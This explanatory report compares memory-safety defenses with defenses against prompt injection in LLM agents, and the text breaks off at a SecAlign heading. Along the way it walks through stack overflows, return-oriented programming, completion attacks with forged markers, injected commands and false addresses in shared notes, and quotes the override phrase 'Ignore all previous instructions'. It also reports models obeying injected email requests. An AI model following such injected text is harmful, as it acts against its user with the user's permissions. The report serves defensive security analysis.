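# Which memory-safety defenses have real counterparts against prompt injection

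## How memory attacks and prompt injection work

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and replies with text. The attacker hides an instruction in text that the model is only meant to process, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows it. Attackers have taken over programs written in C and C++ in much the same way for decades. They feed the program input that spills into the wrong part of memory, until the computer runs that input as if it belonged to the program. CERT.at's *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), an essay from Austria's computer emergency response team, traces both attacks to machines mistaking data for code.

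Processors, compilers and operating systems use a few standard defenses against memory attacks, including non-executable memory, address randomization, stack canaries, control-flow integrity and privilege separation. Many proposals for protecting language models resemble one of these, but the resemblance alone does not show that they work. Each memory defense depends on some condition, and the comparison is useful only if that condition also holds for text. Judging whether it does requires knowing how both attacks work.

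### A stack overflow, step by step

*Smashing The Stack For Fun And Profit* (Aleph One, 1996) explains the basic memory attack with a two-line C function. One line sets aside a buffer, a fixed-size block of memory (here, 16 bytes). The other copies text into the buffer without checking whether the text fits.

A running program keeps track of its unfinished functions in a region of memory called the stack. When the program calls the function, the processor stores a return address there, the location of the instruction where the program should resume afterwards. The function then saves another bookkeeping value, the frame pointer, and reserves room for its buffer. On the example's 32-bit Intel machine, each saved value takes four bytes. The stack grows toward lower addresses, so the buffer sits just below the saved values. Counting upward from the start of the buffer, bytes 1 to 16 are the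 buffer, bytes 17 to 20 hold the frame pointer, and bytes 21 to 24 hold the return address.

The attack then goes like this:

1. The attacker supplies a string longer than 16 bytes.
2. The copy starts at the first byte of the buffer and runs upward until it meets the zero byte that ends the string. It fills the buffer and keeps going.
3. The string overwrites the frame pointer and then the return address.
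4. The function finishes. The processor loads whatever now stands where the return address was, and jumps there.

In Aleph One's first demonstration, the string is a long run of the letter A, whose character code is 41 in hexadecimal. The return address becomes 0x41414141, which lies outside the program's memory, so the program crashes. To run code instead, an attacker puts machine instructions into the string and overwrites the return address with the buffer's own address. The processor then jumps to the buffer and runs the instructions. The attacker still has to work out where the buffer is in memory, which Aleph One also discusses.

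Memory stores patterns of bits, as CERT.at points out, and a pattern counts as code or data only because of how the processor uses it. Nothing in the bytes themselves stops the processor from running data as code.

In a February 2025 *Secure by Design Alert*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI described buffer overflows as still prevalent and called them "unforgivable defects", because the means of preventing them are well known. Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, put memory errors of all kinds at about 70% of the software vulnerabilities reported each year. Using a language such as Rust or Go prevents out-of-bounds writes altogether. But billions of lines of C and C++ remain in use, and defenses for that code have to stop the attack at a later stage.

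### Where the memory defenses act

Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2013), in *SoK: Eternal War in Memory*, divided memory attacks into six stages and worked out at which stage each defense steps in. The stack overflow passes through all six:

1. A pointer, meaning a value that holds a memory address, goes astray. Here the position at which the copy writes runs past the end of the buffer.
2. The program reads or writes through that pointer.
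3. The write changes something that matters, in this case the return address.
4. The new value has to be the right one, so the attacker needs the address of the code to run.
5. The program loads the changed address and jumps.
6. The attacker's code runs.

| Defense | Stage | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Address randomization | 4 | The operating system places code and data at unpredictable addresses. |
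| Stack canaries | 5 | The program checks a random value next to the return address before it returns. |
| Control-flow integrity | 5 | The program checks that a jump goes somewhere its source code allows. |
| Non-executable memory | 6 | The processor will not run instructions from memory set aside for data. |
| Privilege separation | After 6 | The operating system limits what a hijacked program can reach. |

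Privilege separation falls outside the model itself. Szekeres and colleagues leave out permissions and sandboxes (restricted environments for running programs) because these only contain the damage after an attacker has gained control. They count stack canaries as a weak form of control-flow integrity, so the two appear at the same stage of the model.

Attackers found ways around the later stages, and two of them matter for what follows. In a code-reuse attack, the attacker supplies no code. The overwritten return address points to a function already in the program, or to a chain of short instruction sequences taken from the program. Non-executable memory doesn't block this, because the instructions are part of the program's own executable code. Szekeres and colleagues conclude that no policy can stop the attack at stage 6, because a program must be able to run its own instructions.

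A data-only attack changes a program's data without redirecting its jumps. In one example, a program stores whether the current user is an administrator in a variable named isAdmin. An overflow flips that variable from false to true, and the program then runs the steps its programmer wrote but gives the attacker an administrator's powers. Neither non-executable memory nor control-flow integrity stops this attack, because it runs no foreign code and every jump goes where it should.

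### How a prompt comes together

An agent is an assistant that combines a language model with tools, which are functions that ordinary software runs at the model's request, such as reading a file or sending an email. The developer writes the system text, which describes the assistant's role and lists its tools. The user types a request. The model then produces a tool call, the software runs it and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is done.

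Before each turn of the model, the software uses a template to join the system text, the user's request and every tool result so far into one long sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes this process. The only separation between the parts is a set of special markers that show where each one begins and ends. The text of an email that a tool has fetched passes through the same layers of the network, and the same attention mechanism (the part that relates tokens to one another), as the developer's instructions.

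*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines the attack formally. Let *s* be the instruction, *x* the data, *f* the model, and ⊕ the joining of two strings. In normal use the application returns *f*(*s* ⊕ *x*). The attacker cannot change *s* or *f*, but can replace *x* with *x̃*, which combines the original data with an instruction and data of the attacker's own. The application then returns *f*(*s* ⊕ *x̃*), and the attack succeeds if the model carries out the attacker's task in place of the user's. In the paper's example, a hiring manager asks a model whether an applicant has three years of experience with a certain programming tool. The applicant has added a line to the résumé, in white letters on a white background, that tells the model to answer yes.

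Prompt injection resembles a stack overflow in that the attacker writes into a space meant for data and thereby changes what the system does. Williams-King and colleagues sum up the shared weakness as "LLM inputs are also LLM commands". But an overflow requires a bug, a missing length check, while prompt injection works even when the software puts the résumé where it belongs. It is disputed whether training can supply the boundary between data and instructions that the format lacks.

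Researchers distinguish two kinds of prompt injection by the route the attacker's text takes. Direct injection comes through the user's own input and tries to override the developer's system text. Indirect injection comes through material the agent fetches while it works, and its victim is the user, who usually notices nothing wrong. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for attacks that came directly through the chat and higher rates for those that came through tools and outside content.

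The memory defenses are mostly relevant to indirect injection, because there an outsider gets text into the system as data. In this report, "untrusted data" means any text in the prompt that someone other than the user or the developer could have written, such as a web page, an email or a tool result. Jailbreaking is a separate problem, in which the user is the attacker and tries to get a model to produce material its developer has forbidden. It doesn't require text from a third party.

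### The running example: Bob's report

This report uses one example to illustrate all the defenses. A user tells an assistant to send Bob the report he requested in the meeting notes. The assistant has to open the notes, find Bob's email address and which report he wanted, fetch the report, and send it. The notes are in a shared document that an attacker can edit.

In the **command variant**, the attacker adds a sentence to the notes telling the assistant to email a confidential file to the attacker. If the assistant obeys, it takes an action the user never asked for.

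In the **false-address variant**, the attacker puts their own address in the notes as Bob's, where notes often have an address, and adds no instruction. The assistant opens the notes, fetches the right report and sends one email, just as the user asked, but the report goes to the attacker.

If prompt injection means an attack in which text that a model should treat as data makes it follow the attacker's instruction, only the command variant qualifies. Liu and colleagues' definition also requires an injected instruction, so data alone does not count. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes a broader view, in which the attacker wins by getting the agent either to use a tool that the user never asked for or to use the right tool with values the attacker chose. The broader view is more useful here because the false address does to an agent what the flipped isAdmin variable does to a C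 program. In both cases, a single value changes while the sequence of steps stays the same. The false address is therefore a data-only attack, and a defense that looks for commands in the notes will not detect it.

The request itself is also realistic. Ma and colleagues sort user requests by how much they leave to outside content. Some requests specify everything. Others name the action but leave a detail, such as the amount or the recipient, to a document, as the request about Bob does. A third kind leaves the action itself open, for instance by telling the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list. Attacks work better the more a request leaves open. With no defense in place, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in 87.5% of cases where the user left the action open, 63.9% where the user left only details open, and 43.3% where the user specified everything. Typing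 out Bob's address in full would be safer, but it would defeat much of the purpose of having an assistant.

### AgentDojo and the attack success rate

Most of the numbers in this field come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests agents on realistic work with attacks mixed in. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank, each with its own tools and invented emails, files or transactions. The first version had 97 user tasks. Pairing each task with the attacker goals for the same setting gave 629 security cases, and Hofer and colleagues now count more than 900.

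In each case the benchmark places the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email, and lets the agent run. Ordinary code then checks the simulated world to see, for example, whether money was transferred or an email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over asking another language model to judge the outcome, since an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

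The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the system does what the attacker wanted. AgentDojo reports it alongside utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes. Both measures are needed because an agent that refuses to do anything has a perfect attack success rate of zero but completes no user tasks. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports a milder version of this tradeoff for a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls against a list of permitted ones. The gateway held attack success at zero on a small sample of banking tasks, but completed user tasks fell from 100% to 80% because it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient.

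The rate also counts an attack as a failure when the model followed the injected instructions but failed to complete the task. This made weak models look safe in 2024, when Debenedetti and colleagues found more capable models easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often could not finish the attacker's task. The rate also varied by setting, and their attack on GPT-4o worked in 92% of the Slack cases but never for one elaborate goal in the travel suite.

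An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of tries. In March 2026, VentureBeat reported on tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If every try had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed. The lower observed rate suggests that the attack works quickly in some situations, while others resist every attempt. The 200-attempt rate matters more for an attacker who can edit the notes every day.

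AgentDojo is also a fairly easy test. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that a model Meta trained to resist injection let through 1.9% of attacks on AgentDojo, but more than four times that share on AgentDyn's more open-ended tasks.

### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack comes from a fixed list written without knowledge of the defense being tested. One example is AgentDojo's best-known attack, a message that tells the agent it must do the attacker's task before it can do the user's. An adaptive attack is designed or optimized against the specific defense being tested.

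In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, whose original papers mostly reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers repeatedly generated candidate attacks, scored them against the defended system, and kept the ones that worked for the next round. Depending on the defense, the candidates came from gradient calculations, reinforcement learning, automated search or human competitors. Attack success rates rose above 90% for most of the 12 defenses. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and full knowledge of the design, a harsh standard but the usual one in computer security.

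Attackers with fewer means, who may be more realistic, can also get past some defenses. In tests by Ma and colleagues, the attacker sees only whether an injection worked, does not know which defense is running, and gets six rounds in which another language model revises the injection. This raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini from 0% to 28.0% against PIGuard, a filter that screens incoming text for injections. Some other defenses held up well.

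A low success rate for static attacks may now be due to the model rather than the defense. Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 0.3% of cases with no defense installed. *aiAuthZ* found no successes in 20 cases for each of two undefended models from 2026. Even a defense that does nothing would score very well if tested on such a model with these attacks.

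A successful adaptive attack shows that a defense has a hole, but a failed one may mean only that the search was poor. Hofer and colleagues ran an automated search that reached an attack success rate of 45.2% against a small open model and about 5% against GPT-5, and the result depended on which model wrote the attacks. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes regularly on prompt injection, argued that even though one assistant had withstood 6,000 attempts, someone with a better idea might still succeed. An adaptive attack success rate is therefore best read as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

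### The test for a real counterpart

If low scores prove little, we need another way to judge whether a language-model defense is comparable to a memory-safety defense. This report uses a test of its own, based on the memory defense's premise, which is the condition that must hold for the defense to work, such as "the attacker cannot read the secret". A language-model defense is a real counterpart if it meets the same premise. Otherwise, the two only look alike.

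Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert (2026), in *SoK: On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations*, reviewed decades of memory defenses and found that many fail when the assumptions behind them change, even if nobody has made a programming mistake. For example, Rust prevents memory errors, and control-flow integrity stops hijacked jumps in C. Yet when programmers rewrote parts of a protected C program in Rust, the C code could overwrite an address that the Rust code jumped to without a check. Both defenses were sound, but each relied on something that the other half of the program did not provide. Graphics processors raise a similar worry, because they probably suffer from the same memory errors as ordinary processors but lack the basic memory protection that designers have taken for granted elsewhere for two decades. If a defense can fail when moved from one chip to another, its assumptions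 deserve at least as much scrutiny when it is moved from memory to language.

Published breaks are the main evidence, but what they show depends on how they work. If an attack succeeded because the defense's premise was false (the secret leaked, for example), the break is evidence against the comparison. If the attacker went around a defense whose premise held, the break may show only that the defense has the same limits as the original. Control-flow integrity does not stop data-only attacks in C programs, so a language-model version that blocked the command in the notes but let the report go to the false address could still be a real counterpart.

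## Whether a language model can tell instructions from data

Non-executable memory needs a processor that checks, before running any bytes, whether they sit in memory set aside for code. A language-model counterpart would need some way to distinguish instructions from data. Many security specialists think that models have no way to do this, and some think that no amount of training will give them one. If they are right, part of the comparison with memory defenses fails. The claim has several versions, some of which prove much more than others.

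### Next tokens and confused deputies

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack on websites, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). In SQL injection, a visitor types database commands into a field meant for, say, a name. Developers can stop this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. This works because a database handles commands and stored values differently. He argues that a language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, so there is no difference between instructions and data for a similar fix to enforce, and prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

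He suggests treating it as a "confused deputy" problem instead of as code injection. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler whose users could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. When one user named the billing file for the output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

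Hardy argued that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the operator, and could not specify which to use for a given write. He proposed using capabilities, a kind of key that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The user would give the compiler a key for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would have no key for it to give.

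An email assistant fits the description well. It has the user's permission to send files, and it reads text by people who have no such permission. If an attacker adds a command to Bob's meeting notes and the assistant follows it, the assistant acts with the user's permission. Programmers could repair the compiler, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit what a confused model can do, mostly by restricting its permissions.

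A language model that predicts the next token could still, in principle, learn to tell instructions from data. Its predictions can depend on the markers that show where a tool result begins, so it could learn that a command after such a marker never leads to a tool call. But an ordinary model has to learn any such boundary, because no separate part of the machine enforces one.

### Voice and control on one line

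The security technologist Bruce Schneier makes a similar case from the history of the telephone in his 2024 essay *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*. In the 1960s, anyone who played a 2,600 Hz tone into an AT&T pay phone could call for free, and a toy whistle from a cereal box made the right tone. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but the weakness remained as long as callers' voices and the commands to the switch shared a line. In the 1980s, a new standard, Signaling System 7, moved the commands to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Schneier doubts that language models can be fixed the same way, because people want the text they supply to change what the model does.

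Williams-King and colleagues draw the same lesson from memory corruption. They argue that a defender cannot win an arms race when code and data have no clear boundary and the attacker can build inputs of any complexity. Each patch stops one technique and leaves similar ones open. They report that the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" overrode system prompts on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months. They also compare safety training to adding security to the internet after it was built. Training can cover only a fraction of the inputs a model can act on, so an attacker may get past it by writing a request in another language or in base64, a standard way of encoding data as text.

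These are arguments from precedent, and the old attacks used as evidence work much less well on recent models. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay on the same blog, Schneier on Security, calls prompt injection unsolvable but also acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the problem is inherent and how much comes from the way developers train models.

### Measuring the boundary

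*Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) defines a score for how well a model separates the two. If *g*(*s*, *d*) is the model's output for instruction *s* and data *d*, and *x* is a short extra request, the separation score is the average difference between *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), where the request is in the data, and *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*), where it is in the instruction. A model that simply concatenated the two inputs would score zero.

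In practice, the researchers used requests with a one-word answer. For example, a model has to judge whether a product review is positive or negative, and the review contains a request to say what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the request instead of treating it as part of the review. The practical score includes only requests that the model answered when they were in the instruction, and it measures how often the model did not answer them when they were in the data.

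The nine models, all from 2024 or earlier, scored between 13.3% and 73.2% on separation. A prompt that told the model which part to obey raised GPT-4's score from 20.8% to 95.3%. Further training raised the average score of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but the share of requests in the instruction that they carried out fell from 67.8% to 50.0%. Separation is evidently a matter of degree, and developers can change it. But the test used harmless requests from a fixed list, whereas an attacker would search for the roughly 5% of cases in which separation still fails.

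Developers also write the boundary down as policy. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that gives each instruction an authority level. But the model has to apply this ranking, and the attacker is trying to mislead the model.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines what language models use to identify a speaker. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations, to recognize whether text was tagged as coming from the system, the user, a tool, or the model's own reasoning or reply. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of the five tags, so the tag was the only thing a probe could learn. In ordinary conversations, text with a user tag also sounds like a user, so a probe could have learned the style instead.

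They then took real user messages and tagged them as tool output. On four open models, the probes still gave the messages a 76% to 88% probability of being user text and at most 20% of being tool output, so the style of the text affected the probes more than the tag did. They also presented one command to an agent in many framings. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command scored as least user-like on the probes and 70% when it scored as most user-like.

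Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary does not exist in the model's internal representation. A more cautious reading is that the tags leave a trace, since the probes learned to detect it, but an attacker can override it through wording. This is still strong evidence against relying on tags in these models, though it does not settle whether better training could make the tags outweigh the wording.

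### The inseparability theorem

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) try to prove that training can never be enough to make a model tell instructions from data. In a shared embedding, which is the usual arrangement, a token starts out as the same vector (list of numbers) whether it appears in an instruction or in data.

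Let *s* be the trusted part of a prompt and *u* the untrusted part. *Y*(*s*‖*u*) is the model's probability distribution over possible actions, and Π keeps only the "control" decisions, such as whether to refuse, call a tool or write to memory. The model has Semantic-Faithful Control if, for every *s*, *u* and *u′*:

*u* ≡ *u′* ⟹ Π*Y*(*s*‖*u*) = Π*Y*(*s*‖*u′*)

Here *u* ≡ *u′* means the two texts have the same meaning for the task. Rewriting the meeting notes in base64 or adding meaningless characters must not change any control decision, but changing what the notes mean is allowed to.

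The proof has three steps.

1. **The source of a representation is uncertain.** Suppose someone sees one of the model's internal vectors and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The lowest achievable error rate is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical, which makes the guess a coin toss, and 1 if they do not overlap at all. A TV of 0.9 leaves an error rate of 5%. Because the word "send" has the same starting vector everywhere, the distributions of starting vectors overlap and the error cannot be zero. For later layers, where vectors also reflect context, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap.
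2. **Untrusted text reaches the decision.** When the model chooses an action, attention combines information from the whole prompt, including the notes. A model that gave the notes no weight could not find Bob's address.
3. **Training covers finitely many cases.** The same content can take endlessly many forms, and training includes only some of them. Correct behavior on those does not guarantee correct behavior on the rest.

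Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside the shared network can guarantee Semantic-Faithful Control, and therefore that none can perfectly prevent prompt injection. They exempt designs that separate instructions from data by construction, such as those with separate encoders or outside software that authorizes tool calls. They name ASIDE, an architecture that embeds instructions and data differently, as an early example of the separation they want.

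### What the proof leaves open

The proof depends mostly on its third step, which would apply to almost anything learned from examples. Even if a defense cannot guarantee the same decision on some unseen rewriting of the text, it doesn't follow that the decisions differ, as the end of the proof concludes. Passing a thousand tests doesn't guarantee that a sorting program is correct, for example, yet the program may sort every list correctly. A model that refused everything would be useless, but it would satisfy the equation exactly even with a shared embedding, so sharing an embedding does not by itself break the property.

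The first step is also less damaging than it sounds, because position, context and markers carry information about where a word came from. The developer's software can keep outsiders from inserting real markers. Pant and colleagues defend their assumption about later layers by arguing that complete separation would leave a model unable to process both kinds of text in one space. But one number in each vector could record the source while the others carried the content. Whether trained models do anything like this is an empirical question.

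More fundamentally, the property has little to do with ordinary prompt injection. Bob's notes mean different things with and without the attacker's command, so Semantic-Faithful Control allows the model to act differently on the two versions. A model could satisfy the property while obeying every command in the notes, whether in plain English or in base64, and so be defenseless. A model that never obeyed the notes would still violate the property if an extra comma shifted its chance of calling a search tool by a millionth, because the equation requires exact equality. Since the property is neither sufficient nor necessary for resisting injection, the conclusion about prompt injection does not follow from the theorem.

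The property does describe another kind of attack. Pant and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which researchers added nonsense strings to harmful requests that models had refused, and the models then complied. An attacker could use similar strings to make a model follow a command that it ignores in plain English.

A weaker conclusion holds despite all these objections. Finite training does not guarantee that a model will follow even a more relevant rule than Semantic-Faithful Control, such as one that untrusted text must never cause a tool call the user did not authorize. Non-executable memory differs in that it blocks code on a data page whether or not anybody has seen that code before.

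*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) reaches a stronger conclusion about a narrower class of defenses, wrappers that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. It proves that such a wrapper cannot make every output safe if it treats similar prompts similarly and passes safe prompts through unchanged. The proof therefore does not cover a filter that blocks one prompt outright and lets a near-identical one through.

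### What the measurements can establish

Pant and colleagues support the theorem by comparing published system prompts with 50,000 user messages from a chat dataset. Between 61.5% and 82.3% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also occurred in the user messages, depending on the model's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). This confirms that instructions and other text use many of the same words. Machine code and data also use the same bytes, but processors still separate them.

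The second measurement compares the internal vectors that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, produces for the two kinds of text. Pant and colleagues averaged the vectors over each text, using 300 texts of each kind, and computed the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero for identical distributions and grows as they diverge. The discrepancy rose from 0.61 at layer 0 to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at layer 31. The researchers infer that the model partly separates the two kinds of text and then loses some of that separation in the layers closest to its output.

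The theorem requires the distributions to overlap, which the statistic cannot show. For example, the even and odd numbers up to 1,000 have no member in common, so an ideal classifier would always tell them apart, but a measure of this type that compares broad patterns would rate them almost identical. A large value also doesn't show that the model detects the source of the text, because system prompts and chat messages differ in length, topic and style too. Both sets consist largely of instructions, and neither represents untrusted data such as an email or a web page. Ye and colleagues' probes are much better evidence, because their training data held the text constant and varied only the tag.

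In a third test, Pant and colleagues tried five attack techniques on two small models. Both models refused every time, although the attacks changed the length and wording of some replies. The researchers acknowledge that these changes do not violate their property in the strict sense.

Even a perfect internal record of the source would not be enough. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested five ways of reading a model's internal state and scored each by how reliably it ranked attacks above harmless text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a Qwen model, a detector trained to notice injected text scored 0.898 on attacks that failed but only 0.637 on attacks that worked. A detector that measured how far attention had shifted away from the user's instruction scored 0.691 on failed attacks and 0.949 on successful ones. The presence of an injection and its influence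 on the reply evidently affect the model's internal state in different ways.

Gupta and Tembey also cite an experiment by Dong and colleagues on a smaller Qwen model. In 47.0% of the 634 turns where a probe had correctly flagged an injection, the model explicitly noted the risk but took no defensive action. The error formula concerns only the ability to tell an instruction from data, which is separate from the ability to decline to follow it.

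### How far the comparison with memory holds

Pant and colleagues present their comparison in a table, which they describe as explanatory and not part of the proof. A transformer is the type of network behind today's language models.

| Processor and memory | Transformer |
|---|---|
| Shared memory for code and data | Shared embedding space for instructions and data |
| Program counter | Attention |
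| Machine instruction | Token of the system prompt |
| User data in memory | Embedding of the user's input |
| Buffer overflow | Prompt injection |
| Stack canary, address randomization | Classifier that screens text, filter for improbable text |
| Non-executable memory | Architectural separation (proposed) |
| Memory-safe languages | "Semantically safe" representations (an open problem) |

Some of the pairs match only loosely. A canary depends on a secret number, but a classifier that screens text doesn't need a secret. A processor fetches each instruction from the address in its program counter. This is a separate operation from reading data, so the processor can check permission when it fetches. Attention processes the whole prompt together, so it has no separate instruction fetch at which to make that check.

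The history of processors nevertheless counts against the strongest claims. Code and data shared one memory for decades before AMD introduced a hardware bit for marking memory as non-executable in 2003, and operating systems widely supported it by 2004. The processor had no such boundary in 1995, but it would have been wrong to conclude then that it never could. David C and Schneier describe how current models work, which does not rule out a different design.

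But separating instructions from data was easier in memory, because an ordinary program loses nothing when the processor refuses to run its input. Telephone callers likewise did not need their voices to control the switch. Agents, however, often need to act on what they read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns how to use an API from a web page, which means following instructions it found in data. The paper compares this to a browser that loads scripts from other sites. A browser can restrict a script based on the address it came from, while an agent usually has no reliable record of where an instruction came from. The paper leaves open whether the separation can be defined precisely, and whether a practical model could provably respect it.

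### When the user wants the model to obey the document

Whether text is an instruction or data can depend on what the user asked for. If the user says "summarize this email", a request inside the email is data. If the user says "do what this email asks", the same request is an instruction with the user's authority. A filter that sees only the email cannot classify the request correctly in both cases.

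Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested this with thousands of businesslike emails that contained none of the usual attack phrases. Some emails falsely claimed that the assistant already had authorization to reply, and others merely said that an automated reply would be fine. When the user had asked for replies, Llama 3.3 70B correctly sent one in more than 97% of cases. When the user had asked only for a summary, the model should never have replied, but it replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authorization and 49.8% of those that didn't. The false claim made little difference, and the model's main failure was replying when the user hadn't asked it to.

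This failure is not inevitable, because the user's request is also in the prompt. A model, or software around it, could work out from the request how much authority the user has given the email. The boundary between instructions and data still exists, but it depends on the task, so it is harder to enforce than a fixed mark on a page of memory.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack without also blocking legitimate actions. Suppose an email requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The agent should pay only if the statement is true, but the email may look the same either way. The argument holds only if the agent cannot check the statement. Looking up the approval in the company's own records would resolve this case, as it would for a human assistant.

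The false address in Bob's notes raises the same difficulty. It contains no instruction, so even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would let it through. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also acknowledges this limit.

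## Non-executable memory and models trained to ignore instructions in data

Several research groups have tried to give language models an equivalent of non-executable memory by training them to read material such as meeting notes without obeying commands in it. Non-executable memory and this training both rely on marking which material is data, but the mark takes effect in very different ways.

### A permission bit for each page

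Operating systems manage memory in pages, blocks that usually hold 4,096 bytes. For each page, the operating system keeps a page table entry that gives the page's physical location and lists what the program may do with it. On current Intel and AMD processors, one bit in the entry forbids execution. The operating system sets that bit for the stack and other data pages and leaves it clear for pages of program code. It normally makes the code pages read-only, so an attacker cannot write over the existing instructions.

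Aleph One's attack now fails at its last step. The string still overflows the buffer, and the return address still points to the attacker's instructions. But when the function returns and the processor tries to fetch the first one, it checks the page's bit and raises a fault, and the operating system normally shuts the program down.

An overflow cannot clear the no-execute bit, because only the operating system can write to the page tables that hold it. The buffer's contents make no difference either, because the processor checks permission on every fetch, whatever the instruction is. The defense therefore depends on the program's input being unable to change the bit and on the processor always enforcing it.

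### Code-reuse attacks on programs

In 1997 a security researcher known as Solar Designer published the return-to-libc attack, which gets around non-executable memory while leaving both parts of the premise intact. The attack is named after the standard C library, which almost every C program loads. The library includes a function called system, which runs a command supplied as text. The attacker overwrites the return address with the location of system and arranges the stack so that the function receives the attacker's command as its argument. Every instruction the processor fetches comes from the library's code pages, so the permission check never fails.

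In 2007 Hovav Shacham showed, in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, that removing the dangerous functions from the library would not be enough. His technique, return-oriented programming, calls no functions. It uses "gadgets", sequences of a few instructions that end in a return. One gadget might load a value from the stack, another add two numbers, and a third write the result to memory. The attacker fills the stack with the addresses of gadgets in the desired order. Each return takes the next address off the stack and jumps to it, so the stack works as a program whose instructions are gadgets.

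Shacham found enough gadgets in the Linux C library to carry out any computation. Intel's instruction format made this easier. Instructions vary in length and the processor can start reading at any byte, so a jump into the middle of one instruction can produce another that no programmer wrote. Attackers often need only a short chain that has the operating system make their buffer executable, so that ordinary injected code works again.

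Non-executable memory still made attacks harder, because the attacker now had to know where useful code was. In a code-reuse attack, the attacker controls which of the program's instructions run, but the processor enforces the permission bit throughout, so it never runs instructions from a page marked as data.

### StruQ's reserved markers

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) proposes that applications should give a language model its instruction and its data separately, as programmers already do with database queries. The system combines ordinary software that prepares the prompt with a model trained to read the result.

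The software addresses completion attacks. Many applications mark the parts of a prompt with strings that anyone can type, such as a row of hash marks followed by the word "instruction". An attacker can use the same strings in the data to add a fake answer to the user's question, followed by a fake new instruction. This worked 96% of the time on an undefended 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Adding a warning to the prompt not to follow instructions in the data reduced the success rate only to 83%.

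StruQ replaces these strings with reserved tokens, and a filter deletes any text in the data that would be converted into one. The filter repeats until it finds nothing to delete, because removing text from the middle of a string can join the pieces on either side into another reserved token. The filtered data therefore cannot contain a reserved token. This part of the design does resemble a page table, since the attacker's input cannot change what is marked as data.

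But a token has no effect on a model until training gives it one. Chen and colleagues started from a base model, which has only been trained to continue text, because standard instruction tuning teaches a model to follow instructions anywhere in the prompt. They left half of the training examples unchanged. In about a quarter, they added an instruction from another example to the end of the data. In the remaining quarter, they also put a fake answer and fake markers before the added instruction. The target answer always responded only to the original instruction. Because the added instructions came from the same collection as the genuine ones, the model could not distinguish them by topic or style and had to learn to use their position.

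The trained models resisted every handwritten attack at least 98% of the time, with little or no loss in answer quality. They also resisted "near-miss" markers that the filter let through, such as ones with a typo or a missing colon.

Two automated attacks succeeded much more often. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which another language model writes and revises the injections, succeeded in 9% of cases on Llama and 36% on a Mistral model. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses the target model's gradients to choose a string of tokens, succeeded in 58% of cases on Llama and 56% on the Mistral model. GCG requires about 256,000 queries per example and access to the model's weights. Neither attack needed to forge a reserved token. When they succeeded, the filter had worked and the data was correctly marked, but the model still followed the injected instruction.

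### SecAlign and the preference objective

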